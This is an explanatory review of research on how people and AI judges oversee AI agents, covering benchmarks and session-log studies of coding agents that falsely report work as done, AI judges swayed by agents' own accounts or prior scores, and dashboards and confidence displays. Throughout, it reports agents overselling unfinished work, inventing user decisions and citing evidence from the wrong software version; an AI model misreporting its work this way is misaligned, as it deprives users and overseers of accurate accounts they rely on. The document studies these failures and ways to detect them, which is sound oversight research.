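AI developers describe similar behaviour in system cards, the documents they publish about the testing of new models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its Claude 5 cards and acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic.

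OpenAI attributed false claims that its earlier model o3 made about its own actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts during training. It reported that it had reduced the problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but in OverclaimBench 93.6 per cent of their incomplete reviews still came with a misleading report. The problem therefore remained common on tasks that were long but possible, though this does not prove that the training failed, because nobody has run versions of the models with and without it on these tasks.

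### Reports from real coding sessions

None of this shows how often false reports occur in ordinary use. Personal experience is a poor guide, because the people most likely to notice the problem often give agents unusually hard work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), an essay by Ryan Greenblatt, describes agents that oversell unfinished work. Greenblatt adds that such behaviour is more common and more visible in his own work because his tasks are often difficult and hard to check. The essay influenced both OverclaimBench and the next study, which set out to measure the behaviour in everyday sessions.

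Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. The sessions came from Transluce's own work and from SWE-chat, a public dataset of session logs that developers agreed to share. An AI judge, Claude Opus 5, looked for "overselling", where a reasonable user who read only the agent's messages would think the work was in a better state than the transcript supports.

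A case counted as severe if the behaviour was blatant and persistent, or if the consequences were serious, such as untested code going live. The judge found severe overselling in 1.8 per cent of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1 per cent of Transluce's own. The headline figure of about 2 per cent therefore applies to SWE-chat, the public dataset.

Milder overselling was much more common. Transluce found overselling of some kind in 34.7 per cent of the SWE-chat sessions and 5.7 per cent of its own. In a mild case, an agent listed a new sidebar link as "verified working" although the page was behind a login it could not pass. The user could check the link at a glance. In a severe case, a tool meant to collect a user's decisions returned an empty answer 16 times. The agent invented a decision each time and saved them all in a file that other agents would treat as settled.

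The researchers deliberately set a high threshold for "severe". They revised the judge's instructions after reading cases it had marked severe, used a second model to argue against those verdicts, and required the transcript alone to prove the misconduct. These choices reduce false accusations but probably exclude some serious cases. Transluce found it particularly difficult to detect agents that misled users by omission, because this meant checking the entire transcript for a missing action. OverclaimBench can detect such omissions more easily because it has a list of the files the agent should have read.

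In a larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat, for moments when a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. A language model extracted these episodes, and a second pass discarded those without enough evidence, which left 16,118. Two people reviewed 200 of them and judged 93 per cent to be genuine.

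The agent misreported its own work in 22.58 per cent of the episodes, or about 3,600. Typically it described a feature as working or a test as passed, and the developer found that this was wrong. A single session can contain several such episodes, so at most about 18 per cent of the sessions included any. Many other sessions may have contained false reports that nobody noticed or mentioned.

Tang and colleagues also found that inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. The overall rate of episodes per user message fell over the same period, so inaccurate reports did not necessarily become more common. The share rose in both code editors and command-line tools when the researchers analysed those sessions separately, but neither rise was statistically significant.

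Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, used Tang's SWE-chat episodes to study what the false reports contained. They selected episodes in which a developer challenged a claim and the agent conceded, and compared 339 such claims with the records. In 69.3 per cent, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. The rest included wrong counts, evidence from the wrong version of the software, and causes the agent had guessed but presented as fact.

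Many of these claims accompanied real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the code and reported "Done", but it had sent the code to the wrong place, so the developer's request was not fulfilled. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version. A supervisor who looked at the test results or the health check would have found nothing wrong unless she also confirmed that the evidence referred to the right code.

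Resolving a disputed claim took a median of three further user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because a few disputes took much longer. The recorded time excludes the gaps before each user message, so it leaves out much of the developer's own effort. The figures also cover only claims that developers challenged, and a false claim that a developer accepts may do more harm.

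To estimate how common such claims are, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 SWE-chat sessions and took one report from each where possible. Removing unsuitable material left 435 work reports. One researcher compared each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the result. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24 per cent) and three or more in 57.

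The researchers caution that this is not an estimate for the whole dataset, because a session with 20 reports contributed no more to the sample than a session with one, and incomplete records left some claims unresolved. The standard was also strict, since a report counted if a single claim went further than the evidence, even if the rest was accurate.

The same study's result on AI judges is more hopeful than Advani's. The researchers built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that breaks a report into separate claims and compares each one with the transcript. It found 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 per cent of its flags were correct. When they simply asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it found 60 per cent, and 79 per cent of its flags were correct.

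Advani used older models and a different kind of task, so comparing the two studies does not show why their results differ. The gap between the two GPT-6 Astra methods suggests that the checking procedure matters, although the detector and the human labels may be wrong about some of the same cases.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

These studies report rates from under 2 per cent to over 80 per cent, but each divides by something different.

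| Study | Rate | Divided by | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | 80.4% | 774 incomplete review runs | Claiming a full review or not disclosing the gap |
| Advani, tau2-bench | 35.6% overall; 3% to 48% by domain | 1,730 failed runs | A last message that claims success |
| Advani, AppWorld | 75.8% | 1,879 failed runs with a stated status | Writing "success" in the status field |
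| Transluce, SWE-chat only | 1.8% severe; 34.7% in total | 4,788 sessions | Messages that overstate the state of the work |
| Tang and colleagues | 22.58% | 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected | Misreporting the agent's own work |
| Yang and colleagues | 37.24% | 435 work reports | At least one false or unsupported claim |

The rate of false claims depends heavily on the denominator. In the customer-service example, the agent's 150 false claims of success are 75 per cent of its failures, 15 per cent of all its cases and 16 per cent of its claims of success. Advani's 616 false successes on tau2-bench are 35.6 per cent of the failures but only 6.2 per cent of all runs, and OverclaimBench's rate of 80.4 per cent of incomplete runs is equivalent to 54.6 per cent of all runs. A supervisor reading a claim of success most needs to know what share of such claims are false, which none of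 the rates in the table measures.

The definitions differ just as much. Transluce's figures of 1.8 and 34.7 per cent and Yang's 37.24 per cent all come from SWE-chat. The 1.8 per cent includes only cases with blatant misconduct or serious consequences, while the 37.24 per cent includes any case with at least one unsupported claim. The reports that Yang's team used to test their detector contained nearly six checkable claims each on average. These studies and Tang's do not independently confirm one another, because all three draw on the same developers' logs.

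Benchmarks and session logs also have different limitations. In a benchmark, researchers know which files an agent had to read or what the database should contain, so they can detect a false report that would fool any user. But they choose the tasks and often simulate the customer, so the rate of false reports they find may not match the rate at a particular firm. Session logs record real work, but researchers usually cannot restore the original software to test what an agent claimed. The logs also come largely from developers willing to make their work public, and they under-represent private company projects.

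Neither kind of study measured whether anyone believed the agents' reports. Benchmarks score the agent's message without testing its effect on a human reviewer. Session logs show when a developer objects, but if she says nothing after a false report, researchers can't tell from the log whether she believed it, fixed the fault herself or gave up on the work.

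## Experiments on AI judges that read the system's account

An AI judge may have already read and scored an agent's report by the time a supervisor reads it. In the kettle case, the supervisor might see the agent's summary, "refund issued", beside an automated score of 4.6 out of 5. If the judge read only the chat and the summary, its score just restates the agent's self-report, even though the two look like separate sources that agree.

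In the refund example, the agent's claims of success are true 84 per cent of the time. If the judge passes every such claim, 84 per cent of its passes are correct. Suppose instead that the judge checks the payments ledger, and passes 95 per cent of the true claims and 10 per cent of the false ones. About 745 of its 760 passes are then correct, or 98 per cent. The supervisor sees the same kind of score either way, so she needs to know what the judge read.

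Published judges differ in what they read. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares three that decide whether an agent has completed a web task. The evaluator from the WebVoyager benchmark reads the agent's final answer and screenshots, but not the list of its actions. WebJudge reads the actions and selected screenshots, but not the final answer, because it may be false. The paper's own Universal Verifier reads the actions, screenshots and final answer, and gives the screenshots precedence over the agent's claims.

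On 106 runs labelled by outside annotators, WebVoyager's evaluator passed 60 per cent of the failed runs, WebJudge 40 per cent and the Universal Verifier 8 per cent, but each judge used a different underlying model. When all three used GPT-5.2, the figures were 28, 26 and 8 per cent. WebVoyager's evaluator and WebJudge were then almost equal, although only one of them reads the final answer, so this comparison does not show that the self-report caused the errors. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested for this effect by changing the agent's account but not its actions, and found that this could lead AI judges to pass more failed runs.

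### Ratings after a previous score

A judge's prompt can also contain a score from an earlier evaluation, as when a system revises rejected work and resubmits it with the old score attached. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the old score affects the new one. Eight models each rated 20 answers of moderate to good quality from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. There were five answers each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions.

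In the baseline condition, the judge saw only the task, the answer and the scoring guide. In another condition, the prompt added that the answer was a revision. In the anchored condition, the prompt also gave an attempt number and a "prior score", which the researchers drew at random between 0 and 3.99. The answers never changed, so the prior score carried no information about their quality, but the researchers did not tell the judge this.

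The researchers made 192,000 calls to the models and received 185,271 usable scores. The table compares the anchored condition with the baseline.

| Judge | Change in average rating | Change in share of answers passed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
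| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The fall in ratings was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3.1 8B, and the two increases in the last column could be due to chance. The effect was weak for code review and several times larger for the other task types. Despite the large number of calls, the evidence comes from only 20 answers.

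Every prior score in the experiment was a failing score, because work that passes does not come back for revision. The results therefore show that a bad previous score can make a judge harsher, but the experiment did not test whether a flattering score makes it more lenient, which is the greater worry with a self-report. The anchored prompt also added an attempt number, so the results do not isolate the effect of the score.

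In one creative-writing task, the value of the prior score hardly seemed to matter. GPT-4.1 gave the answer an average of 5.00 in the baseline, 4.80 when told it was a revision, and 4.36 in the anchored condition. The probability that its score began with a 4 rose from 7 to almost 100 per cent, whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. The judge may have reacted to being told that the answer had failed before, regardless of how badly. Among three Llama models, only the smallest showed a similar pattern, and the effect was weaker.

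### Wrong labels in a compliance system

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used data from a system that checks messaging campaigns against content rules. Each of its 441 samples had a human label: compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier had agreed with the human label on 219 samples and disagreed on the other 222. The researchers had GPT-4.1 classify all the samples again.

GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of the 222 errors (21.62 per cent) when it worked without the old labels, and 25 (11.26 per cent) when the prompt included the classifier's wrong label. The paper's claim that anchored metadata blocks 48 per cent of error corrections refers to the relative fall between these two rates.

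For the 219 samples that the classifier had classified correctly, the researchers put a randomly chosen wrong label in the prompt. GPT-4.1 was right on 167 of them without that label and on 150 with it. It switched from the right answer to the wrong label in the prompt on 17 of the 167 (10.18 per cent).

Both tests used only wrong labels. In the working system, about half of the classifier's labels were right, and a judge that favoured them would have been right more often on those samples. GPT-4.1 on its own was right on 215 of the 441 samples, slightly fewer than the classifier. So these results do not show that hiding the old labels would make the whole system more accurate. But a firm that used GPT-4.1 to find the classifier's mistakes would find only about half as many with the labels in the prompt as without them.

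### What a warning and step-by-step reasoning changed

The researchers tried two additions to the prompt. One required the judge to analyse each criterion separately, with evidence, before scoring. The other told it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. They first tested both with GPT-4.1 on a single summarisation task, using prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9.

| Prompt | Baseline rating | Anchored rating | Change | Rise in rating for each extra point of prior score |
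|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

Neither addition made the drop smaller. The warning did stop the rating from rising and falling with the prior score, so its effect is easy to misjudge. With the standard prompt, the anchoring formula J = (1 − w)E + wR fits fairly well, since a weight of 0.27 predicts an anchored rating of 3.77, close to the measured 3.82. With the warning, the weight is about zero, so the formula predicts no drop, yet the rating still fell by 0.46. Anchored ratings rose from 3.82 to 4.04 with the warning, enough to pass, but baseline ratings rose by about as much, so a firm that looked only at anchored ratings would be misled.

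The warning worked better on the compliance data. Of the 219 samples that the classifier had got right, GPT-4.1 with the warning got 163 right whether or not the prompt contained a wrong label. Seven of its correct answers still switched to the wrong label, but other answers changed from wrong to right. With step-by-step reasoning, it got 149 right without the wrong label and 137 with it.

With the wrong label present, GPT-4.1 corrected 25 of the classifier's 222 errors. Adding either the warning or step-by-step reasoning raised that to 50. Without the label, GPT-4.1 corrected 66 errors with the warning and 82 with step-by-step reasoning, so the label still reduced corrections by 16 and 32, respectively. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the direct safeguard is to leave irrelevant metadata out of the prompt where the workflow allows it.

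### Sensitivity and criterion

If a judge starts rejecting more work, it may have become better at spotting failures, or it may just have become stricter. Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. Let H be the hit rate, the share of failed cases that the judge rejects, and let F be the false-alarm rate, the share of good cases that it rejects. The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Then:

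Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity measures how well the judge tells failed cases from good ones. The criterion measures how much evidence of failure the judge needs before it rejects a case. A judge with a negative criterion rejects cases readily, and one with a positive criterion passes them readily.

Suppose an AI judge scores the customer-service firm's 1,000 cases, of which 200 are failures. The judge's sensitivity is 2 in every row of this table, and only its criterion changes.

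| Threshold | z(H) | z(F) | c | Failures rejected (of 200) | Good cases rejected (of 800) | Correct decisions (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 138 | 53 | 885 |
| Neutral | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 168 | 127 | 841 |
| Strict | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 187 | 247 | 740 |

The lenient judge makes the most correct decisions because most of the cases are good. A firm that chose its judge by accuracy alone would therefore pick the lenient one, even though it misses the most failures. It passes 62, while the strict judge passes 13.

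### How a detailed account moved the threshold

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) used these measures to study how an account of an assistant's work affects an AI overseer. Five models acted as overseers and reviewed restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. In each task, the overseer saw a user's criteria, the candidate restaurants, excerpts from customer reviews and a recommendation that either met every criterion or broke one. In one task, the user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville that suited a budget, and a review of the wrong choice complained about an $80 meal.

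The researchers then varied the procedural trace, a written account of how the assistant had supposedly reached its recommendation. An overseer's prompt contained either no trace, a four-step summary, a trace stating that the assistant had checked every criterion, or a trace stating that it had also re-examined a particular criterion. When the recommendation was bad, this last claim was false, because it concerned the criterion that the restaurant failed. Half of the prompts named the restaurant that each review described.

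Over 4,551 judgements, the overseers rejected at least 99 per cent of bad recommendations at every level of trace detail, and in 98 per cent of those rejections they named the criterion that the restaurant failed. But they also rejected more good recommendations as the trace grew more detailed. When the reviews did not name the restaurants, these false alarms rose from 39 per cent with no trace to 60 per cent with the most detailed one. For the open-weight model Qwen3-Next-80B, they rose from 58 to 96 per cent. Two Claude Opus models showed no clear trend.

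Averaged over the five models, the criterion moved from −0.94 to −1.58, towards rejection, while sensitivity went from 2.42 to 2.68. Because hit rates were so close to 100 per cent, z(H) depends heavily on a statistical correction for extreme rates. The evidence that sensitivity held steady is therefore weaker than the evidence that false alarms rose.

In about 60 per cent of these false alarms, the overseer's stated reason was that it could not tell which restaurant a review described. Adding the restaurants' names eliminated this reason and made false alarms less common. Even then, false alarms rose from 25 to 65 per cent for Qwen3-Next-80B as the traces became more detailed, and rose less for the other two open-weight models. In some of the remaining rejections, these models treated a criterion as failed because no review confirmed it. Chen and colleagues suggest that a trace with more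 claimed checks gives the overseer more to confirm.

Chen and colleagues' result is the opposite of the one in *Gaming the Judge*, and of Advani's finding that confident closing messages seem to mislead AI judges. One likely reason is that the review exposing the error was always in the prompt. An AI judge that reads only the kettle customer's chat has no comparable evidence to check the summary against. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a trace can hide an error when the evidence is harder to find.

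### Judges that can check the records

Giving a judge access to independent records improves its verdicts. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models as judges with and without tools for inspecting files, databases, office documents and web pages. It rated the judges by F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a judge passes failures or rejects successes. With the tools, GPT-5 mini's score rose from 59 to 72 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64 to 77. More reasoning did not reliably help, as GPT-5 mini with tools did better at a medium reasoning setting than at a high one.

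Because AI judges still make errors, a firm has reason to check results with ordinary code where it can specify the right outcome in advance. In *OpenComputer* (2026), code that read the state of an application agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while an AI judge working from screenshots agreed on 95. A screenshot can look almost right when, for example, an agent has typed two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells. But someone has to write and test the code for each kind of task.

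For tasks without such code, *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that may use an agent's completion message to decide where to look, but needs other evidence, such as a file or a database entry, before it can mark a requirement as met. In the kettle case, the summary would lead the judge to check the ledger for a refund, and the missing entry would count against the agent.

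In three simulated computer environments, this judge passed 5 to 14 per cent of failed runs. A judge using the same model but limited to the observations supplied to it passed 15 to 28 per cent. The new judge also rejected about 80 per cent of false completion reports. Part of its advantage came from declining to decide on 18 to 30 per cent of runs, which Sun and colleagues counted as rejections. In the Android tests, it could also read every data store that the benchmark's own checker used, and a firm may not be able to give its judge that access.

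### From AI judges to human reviewers

The distinction between sensitivity and criterion and the arithmetic of a score that repeats a self-report also apply to people, but the sizes of the effects do not. The models in these experiments judged each case in a separate call, with no memory of the agent's past mistakes and no manager waiting for the result. A supervisor may remember that the agent has invented refunds before, or she may be too tired to check. People do anchor on scores, but Chen and colleagues did not test people, and only experiments on people can show how strong the anchoring is.

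Rosset and colleagues had outside annotators judge each run, then showed them the verdict and scores of an AI judge, the Universal Verifier, and asked whether they agreed. The annotators reversed 16.6 per cent of their judgements about whether the agent had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. Their agreement with the verifier rose from 0.39 to 0.63 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

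According to the researchers, the verifier had pointed out failures the annotators had missed. That is plausible, since the annotators could check its reasons against the recorded run. But no comparison group took a second look without seeing the verdict, so some annotators may have reversed their judgments out of deference, and others may have corrected mistakes that any second look would have caught. The figure of 0.63 is also poor evidence of the verifier's accuracy, because the annotators had already seen its verdict.

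## Studies of dashboards, stated accuracy and confidence displays

The supervisor at the customer-service firm sees the dashboard before she opens any cases. It shows a success rate of 93 per cent, and might also show how confident the agent was in each answer, or a chart or summary of how the agent works. Any of these could affect whether she opens the kettle case and how closely she reads it.

Most of the evidence on such displays comes from experiments in which people worked with a model that gave one prediction or answer at a time. None of the studies described here observed a working supervisor using a live dashboard for an AI agent. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, describe research on AI oversight as either largely conceptual or limited to controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. Applying the results to the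 firm therefore takes some inference.

### A headline accuracy figure

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested whether people follow a model more often after reading that it is accurate. For each of 40 real speed dates, participants recruited online read about the two people and predicted whether one of them wanted to see the other again. They then saw the model's prediction and could change their answer.

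The first experiment had 1,994 participants. Some saw no accuracy figure, while others read that the model had been correct for 60, 70, 90 or 95 per cent of people in an earlier dataset and saw a reminder of that figure beside every prediction. The figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies, but all four made the same predictions about the 40 dates in the experiment.

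Participants who read that the model was 90 or 95 per cent accurate generally followed it more often than those who saw a lower figure or none. They also switched to its answer more often after first disagreeing with it. This could be reasonable, since a model that is right 90 per cent of the time deserves more weight than one that is right 60 per cent. But the stated accuracy changed how people treated individual predictions that were identical in every group. Paying some participants 10 cents for each correct answer made no significant difference.

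After 20 dates, participants saw their own score and the model's, which was 80 per cent in every group. The stated accuracy still affected their answers to the other 20 dates, but much less. It accounted for 6.1 per cent of the variation in switching before the feedback and 1.4 per cent after it.

In a second experiment, with 757 participants, the stated accuracy was either 60 or 90 per cent. It still had an effect after people saw the model get all of the first 20 dates right, but no significant effect after they saw it get only 55 per cent right. A third experiment, with 1,042 participants, widened the gap to 50 and 90 per cent, and the stated accuracy then had an effect even after the model had scored 55 per cent. Seeing poor results can therefore weaken the influence of stated accuracy without removing it.

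In the first experiment, every group followed the model more after seeing its score, including people who had read that it was 95 per cent accurate and then saw it score 80 per cent. Only 3.4 per cent of participants had done at least as well as the model on the first 20 dates, and Yin and colleagues suggest that people compared its score with their own.

The supervisor has no researcher to tell her the agent's true score after 20 cases. She has only her own judgements, made with the 93 per cent figure on her screen. If the agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time and she catches 40 per cent of its failures, she will record a success rate of 92 per cent, which appears to confirm the dashboard. Even if she judged every case correctly, the sample is so small that the agent could easily succeed in as few as 12 cases or as many as 19.

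### Confidence in a single answer

A confidence value is an estimate of the probability that one output is correct. Software can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, or a developer can ask the model how confident it is. A dashboard could show "90 per cent" in either case. As *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out, the model's reply when asked for its confidence is just more generated text, and research has found that such replies tend to be overconfident.

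Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared a model's calculated confidence with the impression people form from its prose. Each of the 301 participants read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right without seeing the calculated confidence. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

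The researchers measured calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy. They grouped answers by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

Expected calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. If the supervisor were 95 per cent sure of success in each of the 1,000 cases and 800 succeeded, her calibration error would be 15 percentage points.

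The researchers also measured discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, using AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5. If a system succeeded in 80 per cent of cases, a supervisor who put the chance of success at 80 per cent for every case would be perfectly calibrated, but her discrimination would be no better than guessing. Her estimates would give her no more reason to check one case than any other.

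The models' calculated confidence was better calibrated than people's estimates, a difference that Steyvers and colleagues call the calibration gap. It also distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones better, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with about 0.59 or 0.60 for people who read the explanations.

On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models. The choice of questions may have contributed, because the researchers selected them across the whole range of model confidence and the models got only 50 to 63 per cent right. Participants used to more reliable answers would have guessed too high. The selection would not explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

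A second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. Each began by describing the model as "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of its answer, and some gave no reasons after that. People were more confident when the wording was more confident, and also when the explanation was longer. Longer explanations did not make them better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements of confidence. A long case summary might reassure the supervisor in the same way, although this experiment tested explanations of answers rather than reports of completed work.

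The researchers then looked only at ratings where the wording happened to match the model's calculated confidence, such as "not sure" on a low-confidence answer. People's calibration and discrimination were better in these ratings. This was a simulation using ratings they had already collected, so nobody used a system whose wording was reliable throughout.

Even with matched wording, people did not answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately. Across those experiments, they chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the model on the same questions, because they lacked the knowledge to correct it. A good confidence signal could likewise help the supervisor decide which refunds to doubt, but she would still need to check the ledger to find out which had gone through.

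### Charts of how a model behaves

A dashboard may also include charts that summarise how a model reaches its results. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists using two public tools that chart how much each input contributes to a model's predictions. The model in the study used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

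The researchers built six common problems into the exercise. For instance, they changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average in the dataset, which produced a spike in the predictions at that age. Only four of the eleven data scientists who did the exercise raised any concern about the age data. One participant noticed the spike and could not explain it, but decided it made sense because the chart clearly showed it. On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

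Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw the normal charts, and the others saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they did not rate it significantly less ready for deployment. Across both groups, about two thirds gave the model a favourable rating. Participants with more experience of machine learning tended to read the charts more accurately and give lower ratings.

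Some people evidently had doubts about the model but didn't change their recommendation. Every participant saw charts, though, so the survey does not show whether charts made anyone more willing to deploy the model. The recommendation also had no consequences, and a supervisor deciding whether to expand a real agent's duties might act on her doubts more readily.

### Plans and summaries of an agent's work

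Many coding agents write a plan before they start and a summary when they finish. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 to learn how people use these plans and summaries. Twelve of the developers used agents daily, and twelve worked at Microsoft, which also employed the researchers.

The developers rarely watched agents at work. When they reviewed the results, some treated the plan as what the researchers call a "faithful proxy" for the agent's actual work. The paper counts five developers in this group, including one who looked at the plan but ignored the steps in between. The researchers also cite the effort developers put into drafting plans, but this is weaker evidence because someone can draft a plan carefully and still check the result.

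A plan can help a reviewer spot a bad approach, but it does not record what happened. In the kettle case, the plan might have been to find the order, issue the refund and tell the customer. It would have been the same whether the refund call succeeded or failed.

Developers used other substitutes for reading the code. Several relied on passing tests, although some stressed that this works only if the tests are good. Others skimmed the agent's summaries. One asked the agent to diagram large code changes, which can make their structure easier to follow but is not independent evidence that the changes are correct. This developer also gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

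The researchers regard these habits as necessary because there is more work than anyone can review in full. The habits were not universal, however. One developer read and approved every line, while others checked prototypes less carefully than production code. Interviews cannot measure how many errors developers missed because of each habit. Mitchell and colleagues repeat the finding about plans when they argue that agents weaken human oversight, but their paper shares an author with the interview study and adds no new measurements of the habit.

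*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on 13 field observations and a survey of 99 experienced developers, is more reassuring. The developers planned the work, actively supervised their agents and gave them only a few tasks at a time. They did not use agents for core business logic, and did not always read the code that agents wrote. The two studies are compatible, since a developer can closely control what an agent is asked to do and still rely on the agent's plan or a test result to judge whether the task was done.

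### Information missing from the display

The supervisor may misread even a correctly calculated success rate if she does not know where it came from. The earlier calculations produced five different figures for the firm's 1,000 cases:

| Source of the score | Success rate shown |
|---|---|
| The agent's own reports | 93% |
| The supervisor reviews every case and catches 70% of failures | 86% |
| The supervisor reviews every case and catches 40% of failures | 92% |
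| The supervisor opens the 80 flagged cases and the firm counts the rest as successes | 94% |
| A complete check of what happened in each case | 80% |

The highest figure comes from the review that left the most cases unopened. With 20 successes and 60 failures confirmed out of 1,000 cases, the true success rate could be anywhere from 2 to 94 per cent. On its own, "94 per cent" looks like the result of checking all 1,000, but a dashboard that listed the unopened cases separately would make the uncertainty obvious.

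A manager reading an agent's success rate needs to know which cases it covers and how many there are. If an agent passes 300 difficult cases to staff and resolves 630 of the 700 it keeps, its success rate is 90 per cent of the cases it kept but 63 per cent of all the cases it received. Either figure could be useful, but a manager who applied the first to every incoming case would plan for far too few staff. A rate based on a small number of cases is also imprecise. An agent that succeeds in 14 of 15 cases has a rate of 93 per cent, but one with a true success rate of 80 per cent would do at least that well about one time in six.

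Adding this information to the screen may not be enough. The data scientists in the survey by Kaur and colleagues had access to a tutorial on the charts, but fewer than 6 per cent could accurately explain what the scores on any of them meant. Many just repeated the axis label. A supervisor could similarly read "AI-verified success rate" without knowing whether the AI had checked the ledger or only the chat.

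## Experiments on people who check a score they can see

At the customer-service firm, software also rates the calls that staff handle. Suppose it gives a call 5 out of 10 when the firm's checklist would give it 8, and a manager sees the 5 before rating the call himself. In an experiment, researchers can deliberately show people a wrong score like this one and measure how much of the error they correct.

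Researchers have run experiments of this kind with teachers, radiologists, tutors, managers and online workers. The participants judged single cases, such as a student's exercise or an X-ray, rather than the AI system as a whole. They did not always follow the AI. Some gave it too little weight, and others declined to use a score because of what it meant for the person they were judging.

### The same wrong mark under two labels

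Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested 1,339 teachers in Greek schools. Each teacher saw one student exercise with five answers and a list of which were right, so they could work out the fair mark by counting. The exercise already had a mark of 5 out of 10. About half of the teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. The rest saw an exercise with only one right answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient.

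The researchers also told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system. The teacher then gave a mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off.

| Error in the mark of 5 | Fair mark | Average gap, colleague label | Average gap, algorithm label | Estimated effect of the algorithm label (95% confidence interval) |
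|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The paper's headline finding is that the gap for harsh marks was 22 per cent larger under the AI label. That figure comes from an estimated effect of 0.30, adjusted for differences between the teachers, such as age, subject and county. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14 per cent.

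The label made no statistically significant difference for lenient marks. But the confidence interval is wide and includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, so this result alone doesn't show that the label had no influence. When Goulas and colleagues analysed all the teachers together, they found that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient errors, which is better evidence of an asymmetry.

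On average, the teachers removed nearly half of the 3-point harsh error when they thought an algorithm had made it, and slightly more than half when they thought a colleague had. They removed less of the lenient error, between 36 and 40 per cent, whether they thought it came from an algorithm or a colleague.

Every teacher saw a mark, so the experiment compares two labels and cannot measure how seeing a mark differs from seeing none. Some teachers might have given the harsh exercise a 6 or 7 without seeing a suggested mark, because they mark strictly or weigh the answers differently. The weight w in the anchoring formula depends on the mark a teacher would give unaided, which the researchers did not collect for these exercises.

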